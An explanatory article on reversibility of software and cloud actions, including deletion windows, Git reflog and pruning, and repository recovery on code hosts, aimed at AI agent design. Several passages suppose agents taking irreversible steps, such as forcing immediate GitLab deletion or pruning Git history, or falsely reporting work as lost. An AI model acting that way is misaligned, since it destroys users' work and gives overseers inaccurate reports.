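# Which software and cloud actions cannot be undone, and what recovery windows mean for AI agents

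## What it means to undo an action

Undoing an action in software means putting things back as they were before it, or as close to that as the system and the outside world allow. How close varies widely, even among actions that take one click. Deleting a branch in Git, the version-control program behind most software projects, removes a name. The work under that name usually stays on the disk for weeks, and one command can bring the name back. A shop that refunds a card payment returns the customer's money, but the charge and the refund both stay on the statement, and the shop may not get its processing fee back. Someone who pastes a password into a public web page can take the page down and change the password, but a stranger who read the old one may already have copied whatever it protected.

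These differences matter more with AI agents, which are language models that act on files, services and accounts by calling tools. Agents act quickly and through programming interfaces, often without a confirmation dialog. They also act on their own interpretation of a task, so the user may not notice a misunderstanding until the agent has acted on it.

### Restoration, compensation and irreversibility

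Restoration means returning a system to a recorded earlier state, as with the branch. Compensation means offsetting an effect with a further action, without erasing the fact that it happened, as with the refund. An action is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the effect. Disclosing a secret is the plainest example.

The word "adequately" leaves room for argument, and two recent papers on agents disagree over e-mail. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) says the sender can compensate for a sent message by sending a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored copy. Each view fits some messages. A second message repairs nearly all of the damage from a wrong meeting time, but none of the damage from attaching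 a customer list by mistake. Whether a correction is adequate depends on the content and the reader, so nobody can work it out just from knowing that the agent used a tool called "send e-mail".

An action can be reversible even if recovery is hard, expensive or slow. A lost file may take an expert a day to recover, an airline may keep a fee for cancelling a ticket, and a hosting company may take a week to answer a request for a backup, but in each case somebody still repairs the loss. Zhai and colleagues blur this distinction a little by also classing actions as irreversible when compensating for them would be prohibitively expensive. Waghmare and Sufi use a five-class scale that puts recovery needing a person, an outside process or unbounded effort one step short of irreversible. That seems better, because a price that ruins a student may be trivial to a bank. A better recovery tool can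 also lower the price, but no tool can undo the disclosure of a secret.

An action can do harm even if somebody can compensate for it later. If a payroll run goes to the wrong accounts on a Friday, the company may recover all the money on Tuesday, but some staff may have missed their rent by then.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. First, there must be a complete record of that state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the person or agent undoing the action must already have the right to write that state back without another person stepping in. Third, no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition but not the second, because it can list every old value without giving anyone the power to restore one.

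A complete record is harder to get than it may seem, even in Git. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project, and people commonly undo one with a soft reset, which moves the branch back by one snapshot and leaves the files unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small test projects. After an ordinary commit, the reset restored the earlier state of the branch, the files and the staging area (the set of changes waiting for the next commit). After a commit that completed a merge of two branches, it restored the same three things but not the marker files for an unfinished merge. A programmer who then committed again would get an ordinary snapshot with no link to the second branch. They chose their tests to probe particular recovery claims and used two text samples for each, so the result shows a gap in a common method but not how often people encounter it.

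Whether an undo is complete also depends on what counts as part of "the state". In a test from the same paper, creating a table with automatic row numbering in SQLite, a small database program, and then dropping it left an empty internal table behind. Few people would mind, but strictly this is compensation, because the database did not return exactly to its earlier state.

Where no history exists, an agent can make its own record through prior-state capture, which means copying what an action will change before running it. A copy made afterward would record only the changed state.

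Undoing an action requires permission to restore the earlier state. Suppose an agent has permission to remove members from a project but not to invite them, and it removes the wrong person. The log holds the exact membership list from a minute earlier, and perhaps no outsider has noticed the change. The agent still cannot repair its mistake, though an administrator could do so in seconds. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on who is trying to undo it, and an agent that knows somebody can fix a mistake may still be unable to fix it itself.

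The condition about outsiders fails when, say, an agent makes a private document public for ten minutes. The agent can restore the old setting, but this does not make the document private again if anyone fetched a copy in the meantime, and the owner often cannot find out whether anyone did.

Outsiders can also act on a changed state without learning any secret. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. Somebody books the last five. The next customer asks for three, and the system refuses. Then the five-seat booking falls through, and the system cancels it. The number of reserved seats returns to 95, but the customer who wanted three has left without them, and the airline's count of refused bookings has risen from 10 to 11. Without the five-seat booking, the flight would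 now have 98 reserved seats. In the paper's model, compensation amounts to plain undoing only when no other operation has read the changed data.

### The life of a deletion

Deletion is the action that most often looks final but can still be undone. In many cloud services, a delete request triggers a soft delete, which hides the data and schedules its removal. During the retention window that follows, someone can still restore the data. A purge then removes it permanently.

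Google Cloud's May 2024 description of its systems gives a time for each step of deletion. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request. A recovery period of up to 30 days may then apply, depending on the service and the kind of request. Removing the data from active systems generally takes about two months from the request, because the storage software reclaims space in periodic sweeps. Backup copies expire within about six months. When a customer deletes a whole project, Google signals the products that hold parts of it. The computing service suspends its operations at once, while database tables enter the recovery period. Restoring the project during that period would save the data, but the customer's website would still have been down for hours.

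Customers cannot count on the full six months to recover their data. Google Cloud describes its backups as a way to recover its own systems after a catastrophe, such as the loss of a data centre, and not as an archive from which a customer can request a file. For most of that period, the data may exist without the customer having any way to retrieve it.

The length of a recovery window is of little use without knowing when it starts. Google Cloud counts the two months and the six months from the deletion request, but counts the recovery period from when the system marks the data for deletion. These starting points are at most a day apart if the company meets its target. A service that counted from a file's last edit would leave far less time to recover old files.

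What the window covers also matters. Google's file-storage service, Cloud Storage, has had soft delete since March 2024. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, the company turned it on at launch for all new and existing buckets (the containers that hold the files), with seven days of protection. This protects the files in a bucket but not a database in the same project.

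Who can carry out the restore matters as much as the length of the window. Outside business hours, a self-service restore, which the user can perform without the provider's staff, is more useful than a longer window that only the staff can use.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the interface. Waghmare and Sufi put a draft into a plain text box on a web page that saved nothing, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. When they opened the page's address again, the box was empty in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. When they reopened the closed tab with the browser's restore function, the exact text returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They controlled the browsers by different methods, so the browser engine may not explain the difference. In Chromium and Firefox, an agent that could only open addresses would have reported the draft lost when it could still be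 recovered.

Finally, a recovery window may be shorter than expected or close early. Customers can change the amount of protection on each Cloud Storage bucket, so an agent that assumes the seven-day default may be wrong. Losing an encryption key can also end recovery early. Google Cloud encrypts the data it stores, and once the key is gone the data is unreadable, even if the backup that contains it won't expire for months.

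### How going back can erase later work

Restoring an old copy removes every change made since that copy, though people tend to think of undo as removing one action. *Reflections on Undo*, an essay on undo in user interfaces, notes that users may find the system in a state they did not predict after an undo, partly because "undo" has several possible meanings.

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after another writer had changed a different paragraph. They tried each on four variants of the file. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other writer's work every time. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it changed nothing and left the agent's mistake in all four files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version,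 removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four. When both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. A test that checked only whether the file matched its starting state would have counted the destructive restore as a success.

Database researchers have long studied this problem. In *The Transaction Concept*, Jim Gray (1981) discusses transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or all fail to. If two transactions change the same value and the first then fails, Gray argues that undoing the first should leave the second one's change in place. He suggests recording the size of each change as well as the values before and after it. If an account holds 100, and one transaction adds 50 and another adds 20, the total is 170. Undoing the first deposit by restoring the old value of 100 would also erase the second, while subtracting 50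 gives the correct balance of 120. This works because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Gray wrote that no one knew how widely the method could be applied.

Researchers at Berkeley tried another approach, for administrators of large systems. A slide presentation, *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, describes its three steps: rewind the whole system to a time before the error, repair the fault, then redo what users had done in the meantime by replaying it. In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) describe an e-mail store they built on this plan, which could keep days or weeks of recorded activity on a single disk. However, replay needs a complete recording of what users did, and it cannot make someone forget a message they have already read, even if the repaired system would have blocked it.

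### Real actions and sagas

Gray also drew the distinction that later work on irreversible actions builds on. He sorted the actions within a transaction by what the system must do if the transaction fails. It can ignore some of them, such as writing to a temporary file. It must undo ordinary database updates, which he called "protected". He called the remaining actions "real" because nobody can undo them once they are done. His examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

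To make a protected action undoable, the system logs the old and new values for each update. If the transaction fails, it uses the log to restore the old values. Gray compared this to Theseus following the thread out of the Labyrinth, and added that doing so did not bring the Minotaur back to life. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, he said the undo button in word processors also uses a journal of old values, and gave drilling a hole in metal as an example of an action that can't be undone this way.

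He proposed delaying real actions. The system records what it intends to do and does it only when the transaction commits, meaning that everything else has succeeded and the result becomes permanent. Each intended action carries an identifier so that a machine that crashes and restarts halfway through does not pay out the cash twice. Zhai and colleagues give similar advice for agents 45 years later. They argue that better planning cannot reduce the consequences of an irreversible step an agent has already taken, so designers should change the tools or postpone such steps.

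In Gray's scheme, committing a transaction is itself a real action. Afterwards, only another transaction, which he called a compensating transaction, can change the result. For example, an employer that has underpaid someone pays the difference. Accountants had followed this rule for centuries, correcting an error with a new entry and never altering the old one.

Waiting works when a transaction lasts a second or two, but not when a travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel over several days. Each company completes its booking as a separate transaction without waiting for the others. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent has to cancel each booking individually. Gray proposed recording, for each completed step, the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it. Where nothing else worked, he suggested, the compensation might simply be a message asking a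 human for help.

The 1987 paper *Sagas*, by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, gave this arrangement its name. Korth and colleagues summarise a saga as a long transaction broken into smaller ones, between which other people's transactions may run. If the saga cannot complete all of its parts, compensating transactions make up for those that have already gone through. A compensating transaction may not abort itself partway, since that would leave the work half-cancelled, in a state no one had planned for. The drawback of sagas is that outsiders see the intermediate results and may act on them.

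For that reason, Korth and colleagues use compensation to reach a state that makes sense given what the operations mean, without promising a return to the earlier state. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop. The sale may have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels that order, removes the customer from the list, or offers a refund or only store credit. A program cannot deduce these decisions from a log of old values.

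Tools for agents may commit a change before there is any chance to cancel it. When Waghmare and Sufi changed a row through an existing SQLite tool, the tool committed the change before it returned, so a later ROLLBACK command, which cancels an unfinished transaction, had nothing to cancel. They restored the old value with a new update, using a copy they had saved beforehand. The update applied only if the row was still as the agent had left it. Where the row had changed since, the update did nothing and left the later value in place.

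## Git: what the reflog keeps and for how long

Committing work in Git makes it recoverable, whereas committing a change in a database ends the chance to roll it back. Git saves each commit as a new snapshot, and even a hard reset or a forced branch deletion leaves those snapshots on the disk. A local log, the reflog, records where they are. With the default settings, someone who loses a commit usually has about a month to find it, and often much longer. Uncommitted edits have far less protection, and some have none.

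### Where Git puts work

A programmer or an agent edits ordinary files in a project folder. Git keeps everything it saves in the object store, a database in a hidden subfolder named `.git`. In this store, a blob is the content of one file, a tree lists the files in a folder, and a commit links a tree to an author, a date, a message and the previous commit.

Git names every object with a hash, a long code computed from the object's content. People usually type only the first few characters, such as `ab1afef`. Because the name depends on the content, nobody can alter a stored commit. Commands that appear to edit a commit create a new commit with a new name.

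A branch is a pointer to one commit. Git finds the branch's history by following the links from each commit to the one before it. When someone commits, Git saves the new snapshot as a commit and moves the branch to it. HEAD, the current position, normally points to a branch, but it can also point directly to a commit.

`git add` puts a file in the staging area, where changes wait to be committed, and immediately copies the file's content into the object store. That copy exists even if the user never commits.

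### Commands that abandon commits

Four common commands can leave commits with no branch leading to them:

- `git reset --hard`, given an older commit, moves the current branch back to it and makes the files match.
- `git branch -D` deletes a branch's name, even if its work is on no other branch.
- `git commit --amend` writes a replacement for the latest commit and moves the branch to the replacement.
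- `git rebase` copies a run of commits onto a different starting point and moves the branch to the copies.

The old commits stay in the object store after each of these commands. A hard reset is the most dangerous because it also overwrites uncommitted edits, which the reflog can't recover.

Newer versions of Git have more ways to rewrite history. According to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026), the experimental `git history` command can reword or split an older commit without touching the working files, and it updates every branch that builds on that commit. The draft notes for Git 2.56 list a version that drops a commit. These commands also write new commits and leave the old ones behind. Because they can move several branches at once, a user who wants to undo the change may have to look up each branch's earlier position separately.

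### Recovering a commit with the reflog

Git keeps one log for HEAD and one for each branch. Whenever HEAD or a branch moves, Git adds an entry to the corresponding log with the old position, the new position, the time and the reason.

*Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a chapter of Git's online book, shows how to recover commits after a hard reset. In its example, a branch has five commits, and the reset moves it back to the third. `git log`, which lists the current branch's history, now shows only three. `git reflog` lists HEAD's positions, newest first. The top entry is the reset, and the next is commit `ab1afef`, where the branch stood before. Running `git branch recover-branch ab1afef` creates a new branch at that commit, which brings back both missing commits because the fifth links to the fourth. If the list is long and the entries look alike, `git log -g` shows them with full dates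 and messages.

A second hard reset, to `ab1afef`, would also recover the commits, but it would overwrite any uncommitted edits made since the mistake. Creating a new branch doesn't change the working files, so the user can compare the two versions before choosing one.

Recovery after `git branch -D` is slightly harder, because Git deletes the branch's own log along with the branch. HEAD's log still leads to the commits if the user made them with that branch checked out, but it has no record of a branch the user never switched to. Git also prints the hash of a branch's last commit when it deletes the branch, and it prints a hash for every new commit. An agent's record of its terminal session often contains these hashes, so it can replace a missing log. Anyone with the hash can create a new branch at that commit for as long as the objects exist.

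### Recovering a commit without the reflog

Git's example in the same chapter goes on to delete the recovery branch and the whole `.git/logs` folder, so no branch or log entry leads to the two commits. They can still be found with `git fsck --full`, an integrity check that lists objects no other object points to. It lists two blobs, a tree and the commit `ab1afef`, each marked "dangling". The earlier commit isn't listed because `ab1afef` points to it. Creating a new branch at `ab1afef` recovers both commits.

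The list gives only types and hashes, with no dates, messages or branch names. `git show <hash>` displays an object's contents, but a busy repository may have hundreds of candidates, most of them left over from amends and rebases.

By default, `git fsck` treats reflog entries as references, so it does not report a commit as dangling while the reflog still records it. An agent that runs `git fsck` without checking `git reflog` might see an empty list and report that the work is gone, when `git reflog` would still show it. Adding `--no-reflogs` to `git fsck` makes such commits appear.

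### When entries expire and objects disappear

A commit disappears only after its reflog entries expire and Git prunes its objects. The manual for `git gc`, Git's garbage-collection command, lists the defaults (version 2.55, June 2026).

Reflog entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 days if their commits are no longer in the history of the branch's current tip. Such entries usually come from amends and rebases, and according to the manual, their limit is shorter because most users will want to be rid of them sooner.

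`git gc` prunes unreachable objects that are more than two weeks old. It keeps anything reachable from the branches, tags, staging area and reflogs, or from the local records of where a server's branches stood. A note attached to a commit does not protect that commit from pruning.

The two-week grace period mainly protects running programs. A command may have written an object but not yet created a reference to it, and deleting the object at that moment could corrupt the repository. People can also use the grace period to recover lost work, but Git's online book overstates its length, stating that garbage collection removes unreachable objects after "a few months".

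Git does both steps as part of repository maintenance, not on a timer. Many Git commands finish by checking whether maintenance is needed. For years this check ran `git gc --auto`, which by default does nothing until the repository has more than about 6,700 loose objects (objects stored in their own files) or more than 50 packs (files that each hold many objects). Past either limit, its cleanup includes expiring old reflog entries.

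### What changed in Git 2.54

Git 2.54, released in April 2026, changed the default to the "geometric" strategy. The limits of 6,700 and 50 still apply to `git gc --auto`, and users can restore the old behaviour by setting `maintenance.strategy` to `gc`.

The old method sometimes rewrote the entire object store into one pack. In *builtin/maintenance*, the notes to his code change, Steinhardt (2026) calls this wasteful in small and medium-sized repositories and possibly prohibitive in large ones. The new method aims for a series of packs in which each has at least twice as many objects as the next smaller one. Packs of 1,000, 3,000 and 50,000 objects fit this rule. If a pack of 900 is added, Git merges it with the packs of 1,000 and 3,000 to make one of 4,900 and leaves the largest pack unchanged.

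These merges do not check whether objects are reachable, so abandoned commits go into the new pack too. Git moves unreachable objects into a separate "cruft pack" only when a merge would include every pack, which happens once the repository has grown a great deal. A later full repack can delete them when they are old enough. Steinhardt accepted that unreachable objects would now stay for "far longer". He suggested that Git could force a full repack when the largest pack had gone untouched for some time, but left that for later.

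The reflog may now lose entries sooner. Under the old default, automatic maintenance did not expire reflog entries unless the object store also needed maintenance. Under the new default, Git's settings trigger reflog cleanup separately, when HEAD's log has 100 expired entries. A repository can therefore lose reflog entries months before it loses the commits they point to, and those commits must then be found with `git fsck`.

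The change also broke some of Git's own tests. Steinhardt explained that the tests give every commit, and therefore its reflog entries, a date in 2005. Once the reflog had its own trigger, Git treated entries written a second earlier as decades old and deleted them. The same could happen outside the tests, since a script that backdates commits by setting the committer date also backdates their reflog entries.

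The draft release notes for Git 2.55 and for 2.56 list no further change to these defaults.

In some repositories, Git deletes nothing automatically. `git maintenance start` schedules background upkeep, normally using an "incremental" strategy whose tasks do not delete any data, according to Git's maintenance manual. The command also turns off the maintenance checks that Git otherwise runs after ordinary commands, so abandoned commits stay until someone runs garbage collection by hand.

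### A commit dropped on day 10

Suppose a programmer makes a commit on day 0 and drops it with a hard reset on day 10. No other branch or tag leads to it, and all settings are at their defaults.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Git stores the commit and logs the move to it. |
| 10 | The reset moves the branch back, and Git logs the move away from the commit. |
| 14 | The commit reaches two weeks of age, but the reflog still protects it. |
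| 30 | The entry from day 0 can expire. |
| 40 | The entry from day 10 can expire. After that, nothing leads to the commit. |
| After 40 | A full collection can delete the commit. |

The last protection ends on day 40 because the reset's own entry records the dropped commit as the old position, and Git counts both the old and new positions as in use. The manual does not state this explicitly, so day 30 is the more cautious deadline. The commit may also be harder to spot after day 30, because `git reflog` prints only the position where each move ended, and the reset ended at a different commit. The dropped commit's hash is still in the log file, usually `.git/logs/HEAD`, as the starting point of the reset.

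Git counts the two weeks from the object's modification time, however recently its last reflog entry expired. The two weeks are therefore not added to the 30 days, and the commit may not last until day 54. If Git wrote the commit on day 0 and has not touched it since, the commit is well over two weeks old by day 41, and a single run of `git gc` that day can both expire the last entry and delete the commit.

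The modification time can change, though, because an object in a pack takes the pack's date. If garbage collection runs on day 35, while the reflog still protects the commit, Git may copy the commit into a new pack dated day 35. On day 41 the commit then counts as six days old, and it remains too recent to delete until day 49. According to Git's manual, most operations that store the same object again also refresh its date. A recent object also protects everything it links to, so an old abandoned commit survives if a recent commit builds on it.

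All these dates mark when deletion becomes possible. If garbage collection doesn't run, the commit and its reflog entry may still be there a year later. A small project may take a long time to gather 100 expired entries, and a project that nobody opens gets no maintenance unless somebody has scheduled it. But anyone can run `git gc` on day 41, which could delete the commit then.

### Closing the window at once

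Two commands can end the recovery period in seconds. `git reflog expire --expire=now --all` empties the logs, and `git gc --prune=now` then deletes every unreachable object, whatever its age. On day 11 of the example, the second command alone would not delete the commit, because the reflog would still lead to it. Setting the expiry and pruning periods to "now" in Git's configuration has the same effect as both commands at every garbage collection.

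People sometimes have good reason to remove a file from Git's history permanently, such as a huge one committed by mistake. In an example from Git's chapter on recovery, someone adds an archive of nearly 5 MB and deletes it in the next commit. The repository is still nearly 5 MB because the earlier commit contains the file. The user then rewrites the history without it, but the reflog and some backup references left by the rewriting tool still point to the old commits. Removing those and running `git gc` cuts the packed data to 8 KB, but the archive remains as a loose object until the user runs `git prune --expire now`.

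According to Git's manual, deleting objects immediately also risks corrupting the repository if another process is writing to it, as could easily happen when several agents share one object store. An agent that has to free disk space might treat these commands as routine cleanup, although they can make every earlier mistake in the repository permanent.

A user can also lengthen the window by setting the expiry and pruning periods to "never", which stops the automatic deletions but uses more disk space. The `--expire-to` option saves pruned objects in a separate folder. The simplest protection is to create a branch at the commit beforehand, for example with `git branch before-cleanup`. Git then keeps the commit for as long as the branch exists.

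### What the reflog does not protect

The reflog lists positions in the commit history, so it cannot recover content that was never committed. If someone edits a tracked file and then runs `git reset --hard` or `git restore` before staging the edit, Git has no copy of the edit. A text editor or system backup may have one.

Git also cannot recover untracked files, which have never been added to it. `git clean -f` deletes them without moving them to a trash folder. With `-d` it also removes untracked folders, and with `-x` it includes files that the project tells Git to ignore. Ignored files are often build output, which a program can regenerate, but they may also be local databases or settings files with passwords. `git clean -n` lists what the command would delete without deleting it.

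Staged content is safer, because `git add` has already copied it into the object store. If someone stages a file, changes it and stages it again, the store holds both versions. A hard reset clears the staging area but leaves both versions in the store. `git fsck --lost-found` writes these dangling blobs to a folder inside `.git`, without their file names, and the user can search them for a remembered phrase. No reflog entry protects the blobs, so garbage collection can delete them once they are two weeks old.

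A dropped stash can often be recovered too. `git stash` saves uncommitted changes as commits, although it leaves out untracked files unless the user asks for them. Stashes on the list do not expire by default. If the user drops one, Git prints its hash, and `git stash apply` with that hash brings the changes back. Without the hash, the user has to look for the stash with `git fsck`. Dropping a stash does not start a new two-week period, so the next garbage collection may remove one that had been on the list for a month. As of Git 2.55, `git checkout -m`, which carries uncommitted changes to another branch, can save them in a stash. In earlier versions, the user had only one chance to resolve any conflicts.

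Deleting the `.git` folder removes the object store, the reflog and the stashes. The working files remain, but the history survives only in other copies of the repository. Discarding a container, the temporary environment in which many coding agents run, usually removes the working files as well. Cloning a repository does not copy its reflog, so a fresh clone's reflog does not list commits abandoned in the old container. An agent can protect its commits by pushing them to a server before the container closes.

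Removing a worktree can make commits hard to find. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same repository, and several agents can use separate worktrees to work in parallel. Worktrees share the object store and the branch logs, but each has its own HEAD and HEAD log, and removing a worktree deletes its HEAD log. If the agent committed to a branch, its work can still be found through the branch. If it committed with HEAD pointing straight to a commit, the deleted log may have been the only record of where the work was, and someone has to search for it with `git fsck`. If someone deletes a worktree's folder by hand, `git gc` removes the leftover records, including the log, after three months by default.

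Git servers usually store repositories without working files, which keep no reflog unless an administrator turns it on. After a forced push, which replaces a branch on the server, recovery may depend on someone's local copy or on whatever the hosting company keeps.

### Jujutsu's operation log

Jujutsu, a newer version-control program that can store its commits in a Git repository, can recover some uncommitted work that Git would lose. At the start of almost every command, it saves the working files as a commit, with no need for `git add`. Suppose an agent edits a file, runs `jj status` and then overwrites the file by mistake. The user can recover the edited version because `jj status` saved it, which `git status` would not have done.

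Jujutsu also keeps an operation log, which records the state of the whole repository after each operation, including the position of every branch and the latest snapshot of the working files. `jj op log` lists the operations, and `jj undo` reverses the latest one. `jj op restore` returns the repository to its state after a chosen operation, while `jj op revert` reverses a single earlier operation and tries to keep the later ones. A rebase that moves three branches is one entry in this log, whereas a Git user may have to consult three reflogs to put the branches back. Restoring an old state is also an operation, so the user can reverse it.

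Jujutsu takes snapshots only when one of its commands runs, unless the user sets up file monitoring. If an agent writes a file twice between commands, the first version is lost. By default Jujutsu also skips ignored files and new files larger than about 1 MB, so it may have no copy of a deleted settings file or local database. The operation log is on the same disk as the project and is lost with it. Undoing a push in Jujutsu does not retract anything from the server.

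Operations stay in the log until somebody discards them with `jj op abandon`, rather than expiring after 30 or 90 days, so the log uses more disk space over time. A separate command, `jj util gc`, cleans up the data after operations are discarded. Automatic snapshots also make it easier to store a secret by accident. If someone saves a password in a new file that no ignore rule covers, the next `jj` command copies it into the repository.

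## Code hosting: deleted repositories, deleted branches and forced pushes

Most teams share their Git repositories through a host such as GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. The host has its own copy of the commits, so a programmer who loses a laptop can download the project again. But an agent with the right permissions can delete that shared copy. The hosts offer ways to recover deleted repositories and branches, but the rules differ from those of a local repository. Old commits on a host may also stay readable to strangers long after their owner wanted them gone.

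### What a host stores besides Git data

Besides commits, branches and tags, a hosted repository usually has issues (numbered reports of bugs and tasks) and pull requests (called merge requests on GitLab), in which someone proposes merging one branch into another and colleagues comment on the changes. The host may also store releases (finished versions, often with files to download), a wiki, a list of who may change the project, and settings for automation that runs tests or publishes a website. GitLab's *Manage projects* lists many of these among the contents of a project.

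An ordinary clone copies only the Git data. If someone deletes a hosted repository and a colleague pushes a clone to a new one, this recovers the code but not the discussion about it. The host's restore function is therefore useful even when every commit is safe elsewhere.

### Restoring a repository on GitHub

GitHub lets owners restore many deleted repositories within 90 days. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, people can restore repositories from their personal account, and an organization's owners can restore the organization's repositories. The owner clicks "Restore" next to the repository in the list of deleted repositories, found in the account's or organization's settings, and confirms after reading a warning.

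A deleted repository can take up to an hour to become available for restoration. An agent that deletes the wrong repository and checks a minute later might wrongly report it as permanently lost instead of checking again later.

According to GitHub's *Deleting a repository*, an organization's owners and anyone with admin rights on a repository can delete it, unless a policy prevents them. Only the organization's owners can restore it. An agent with admin rights on a single repository can therefore delete it by mistake and be unable to restore it.

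Forks can also block a restore. A fork is a copy of a repository that stays linked to the original on GitHub, often under another person's account. The original, its forks and any forks of those forks make up a fork network. An owner cannot restore a repository while any other repository remains in its network. Deleting a public repository leaves its forks in place, so even one stranger's fork can block the restore. Deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, including colleagues' copies, so none remain to block the restore. Someone who deletes their own fork by mistake cannot restore it while the original remains in the network.

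In these cases, only owners on paid plans can ask GitHub's support staff to restore the repository. The owner of a popular project on a free plan may have to rebuild it from a clone or a fork, without its old issues and pull requests.

### What does not come back

GitHub.com's current instructions list only team permissions as lost when a deleted repository is restored. An administrator can grant them again but needs to know which teams had access, so that list is worth saving before deleting a repository. In July 2025, GitHub also warned that release attachments would not be restored and that restored issues would have no labels, but it has since removed both warnings. Restored repositories may now include attachments and labels, but the change in wording does not prove it, so a project that depends on its release files should keep copies elsewhere.

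The rules are different for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. An enterprise owner can restore a deleted repository from the site's administration pages, usually within 90 days. After that, the server purges the repository unless a legal hold applies. According to GitHub's manual, a restore does not bring back release attachments or team permissions, and a repository from a fork network comes back detached from it.

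### GitLab and Bitbucket

| Service | Recovery period | Who can restore | Can a user skip the waiting period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab.com | 30 days | A project Owner | No, but a user can ask support to delete a project at once |
| GitLab on a customer's own servers | 30 days by default, adjustable from 1 to 90 | A project Owner | Yes, by default |
| Bitbucket Cloud | 7 days | Atlassian's support staff | There is no waiting period to skip, because recovery relies on backups |

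GitLab marks a project for deletion and stops its scheduled automation, then deletes it after a waiting period. During that period, anyone with the Owner role can restore the project from its settings. Deleting a project requires the same role, so an agent that can delete one can normally restore it too. On GitLab.com, the waiting period was seven days until 10 July 2025, when GitLab extended it to 30 days (GitLab, 2025). On a customer's own servers, an administrator sets the period, as GitLab's *Visibility and access controls* explains.

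Owners on GitLab.com could once skip the recovery period by deleting a project a second time. GitLab's *Rollout of allow_immediate_namespaces_deletion* scheduled this option to end on 20 October 2025. Customers' own servers still allow it by default, according to GitLab's *Add the allow_immediate_namespaces_deletion application settings*. A program can request immediate deletion through the API with the parameter `permanently_remove`. GitLab's *Support disabled immediate deletion in groups and projects API* states that the parameter will not work where the option is off. An agent that finds a project still listed as pending deletion might use this parameter to finish deleting it, which would end the recovery period.

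GitLab cancels a project's deletion if the user who scheduled it has lost access to the project by the time the waiting period ends. Removing a misbehaving agent's account from a project therefore also stops the agent's pending deletion of that project. But the deletion goes ahead if the account regains its Owner role before the deletion job runs, so restoring the project by hand is safer. After the deletion has run, the restore function no longer works, although GitLab's *Infrastructure Department Frequently Asked Questions* says the data remains in backups for up to two weeks.

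An agent asked to tidy up old GitLab projects could archive them instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a project read-only and keeps its data indefinitely, and an Owner can reverse it. It also takes down any website published from the project, closes open merge requests from forks and removes the links to those forks. The website stays down after unarchiving until someone runs the project's automation again.

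Bitbucket's owner, Atlassian, takes hourly snapshots and keeps them for seven days. *Does Bitbucket Cloud backup my repositories?* says support staff can help recover the core content of a repository deleted within that time, but not its metadata. Only members of paid workspaces can open a support ticket, according to *Prerequisites to raise a support ticket with Bitbucket Cloud*.

Customers who asked Atlassian to restore deleted repositories have had mixed results. In December 2025, forum user Allan.Hotchkiss (2025) deleted a company repository after downloading what seemed to be a complete backup, then found that the backup held only the main branch. An Atlassian employee restored the repository two days after the request, with a date added to its name. In April 2026, JanetGilbert (2026) reported that support no longer offered any way to restore a deleted repository, although less than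 seven days had passed. That August, an Atlassian partner, Gabriela - LeanZero (2026), quoted two Atlassian statements that are hard to reconcile. In one, Atlassian offers the seven-day restore, and in the other, it says it doesn't use its backups to reverse destructive changes that customers make themselves.

A Bitbucket customer should not count on a deleted repository being restored. Atlassian's *Reinstating deleted Bitbucket repositories from a local copy* describes rebuilding the repository from a clone, which works only if someone has one with most or all of the branches.

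### Recovering a deleted branch

The easiest way to recover a deleted branch on GitHub is through its pull request. GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* says users can restore the head branch (the one with the proposed changes) of a closed pull request from the pull request's page. They do not need a clone or the commit's hash.

This works because GitHub keeps a separate reference to the commits in each pull request, such as `refs/pull/589/head`. These references protect the commits from garbage collection, and ordinary users cannot change them. The forum thread *Is there an expiry time on restoring a deleted branch* quotes a 2013 reply from GitHub support saying that GitHub keeps the references indefinitely and sets no time limit on restoring a branch. The quotation is second-hand, and the person who started the thread could not find this policy in GitHub's documentation.

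If a branch never had a pull request, recovering it from the host requires the hash of its last commit. While tidying up, Trinder (2020) deleted a branch he still needed from both his GitHub fork and his own computer, which also closed his open pull request. He recovered the branch using the commit's hash. An agent can make recovery easier by recording the hash of each branch's last commit before deleting the branch.

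### Undoing a forced push

The host rejects an ordinary push if it would remove commits from the host's branch. `git push --force` overrides this check, so it can remove a colleague's work. In *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, Leon recommends `--force-with-lease`, which stops the push if someone has added work since the sender last fetched from the host. An agent can accidentally defeat this protection by fetching just before it pushes. The fetch updates its record of the host's branch, so the push goes through even if the agent has not included the new commits in its own branch.

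To undo a forced push, someone needs the hash of the commit where the branch stood before. They can then take three steps:

1. Run `git fetch origin <hash>` to download the old commit and its history.
2. Run `git branch rescued <hash>` to create a branch at that commit.
3. Compare the two versions, then push the rescued branch under a new name or merge it into the current one.

Activity records often contain the hash of a lost commit. GitHub publishes a feed of events for public repositories, and each push event includes a "before" value, the hash of the commit at the tip of the branch before the push. GH Archive, an independent project, has saved this feed since 2015. GitLab lists pushes on a project's activity page and removes entries after three years. These records help locate lost commits but do not contain the code.

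A colleague's clone may contain the code itself. If the colleague has not fetched since the forced push, the clone's record of the host's branch still points to the old commit. If they have fetched since then, the old commit may still be in the clone's object store, depending on Git's local expiry periods.

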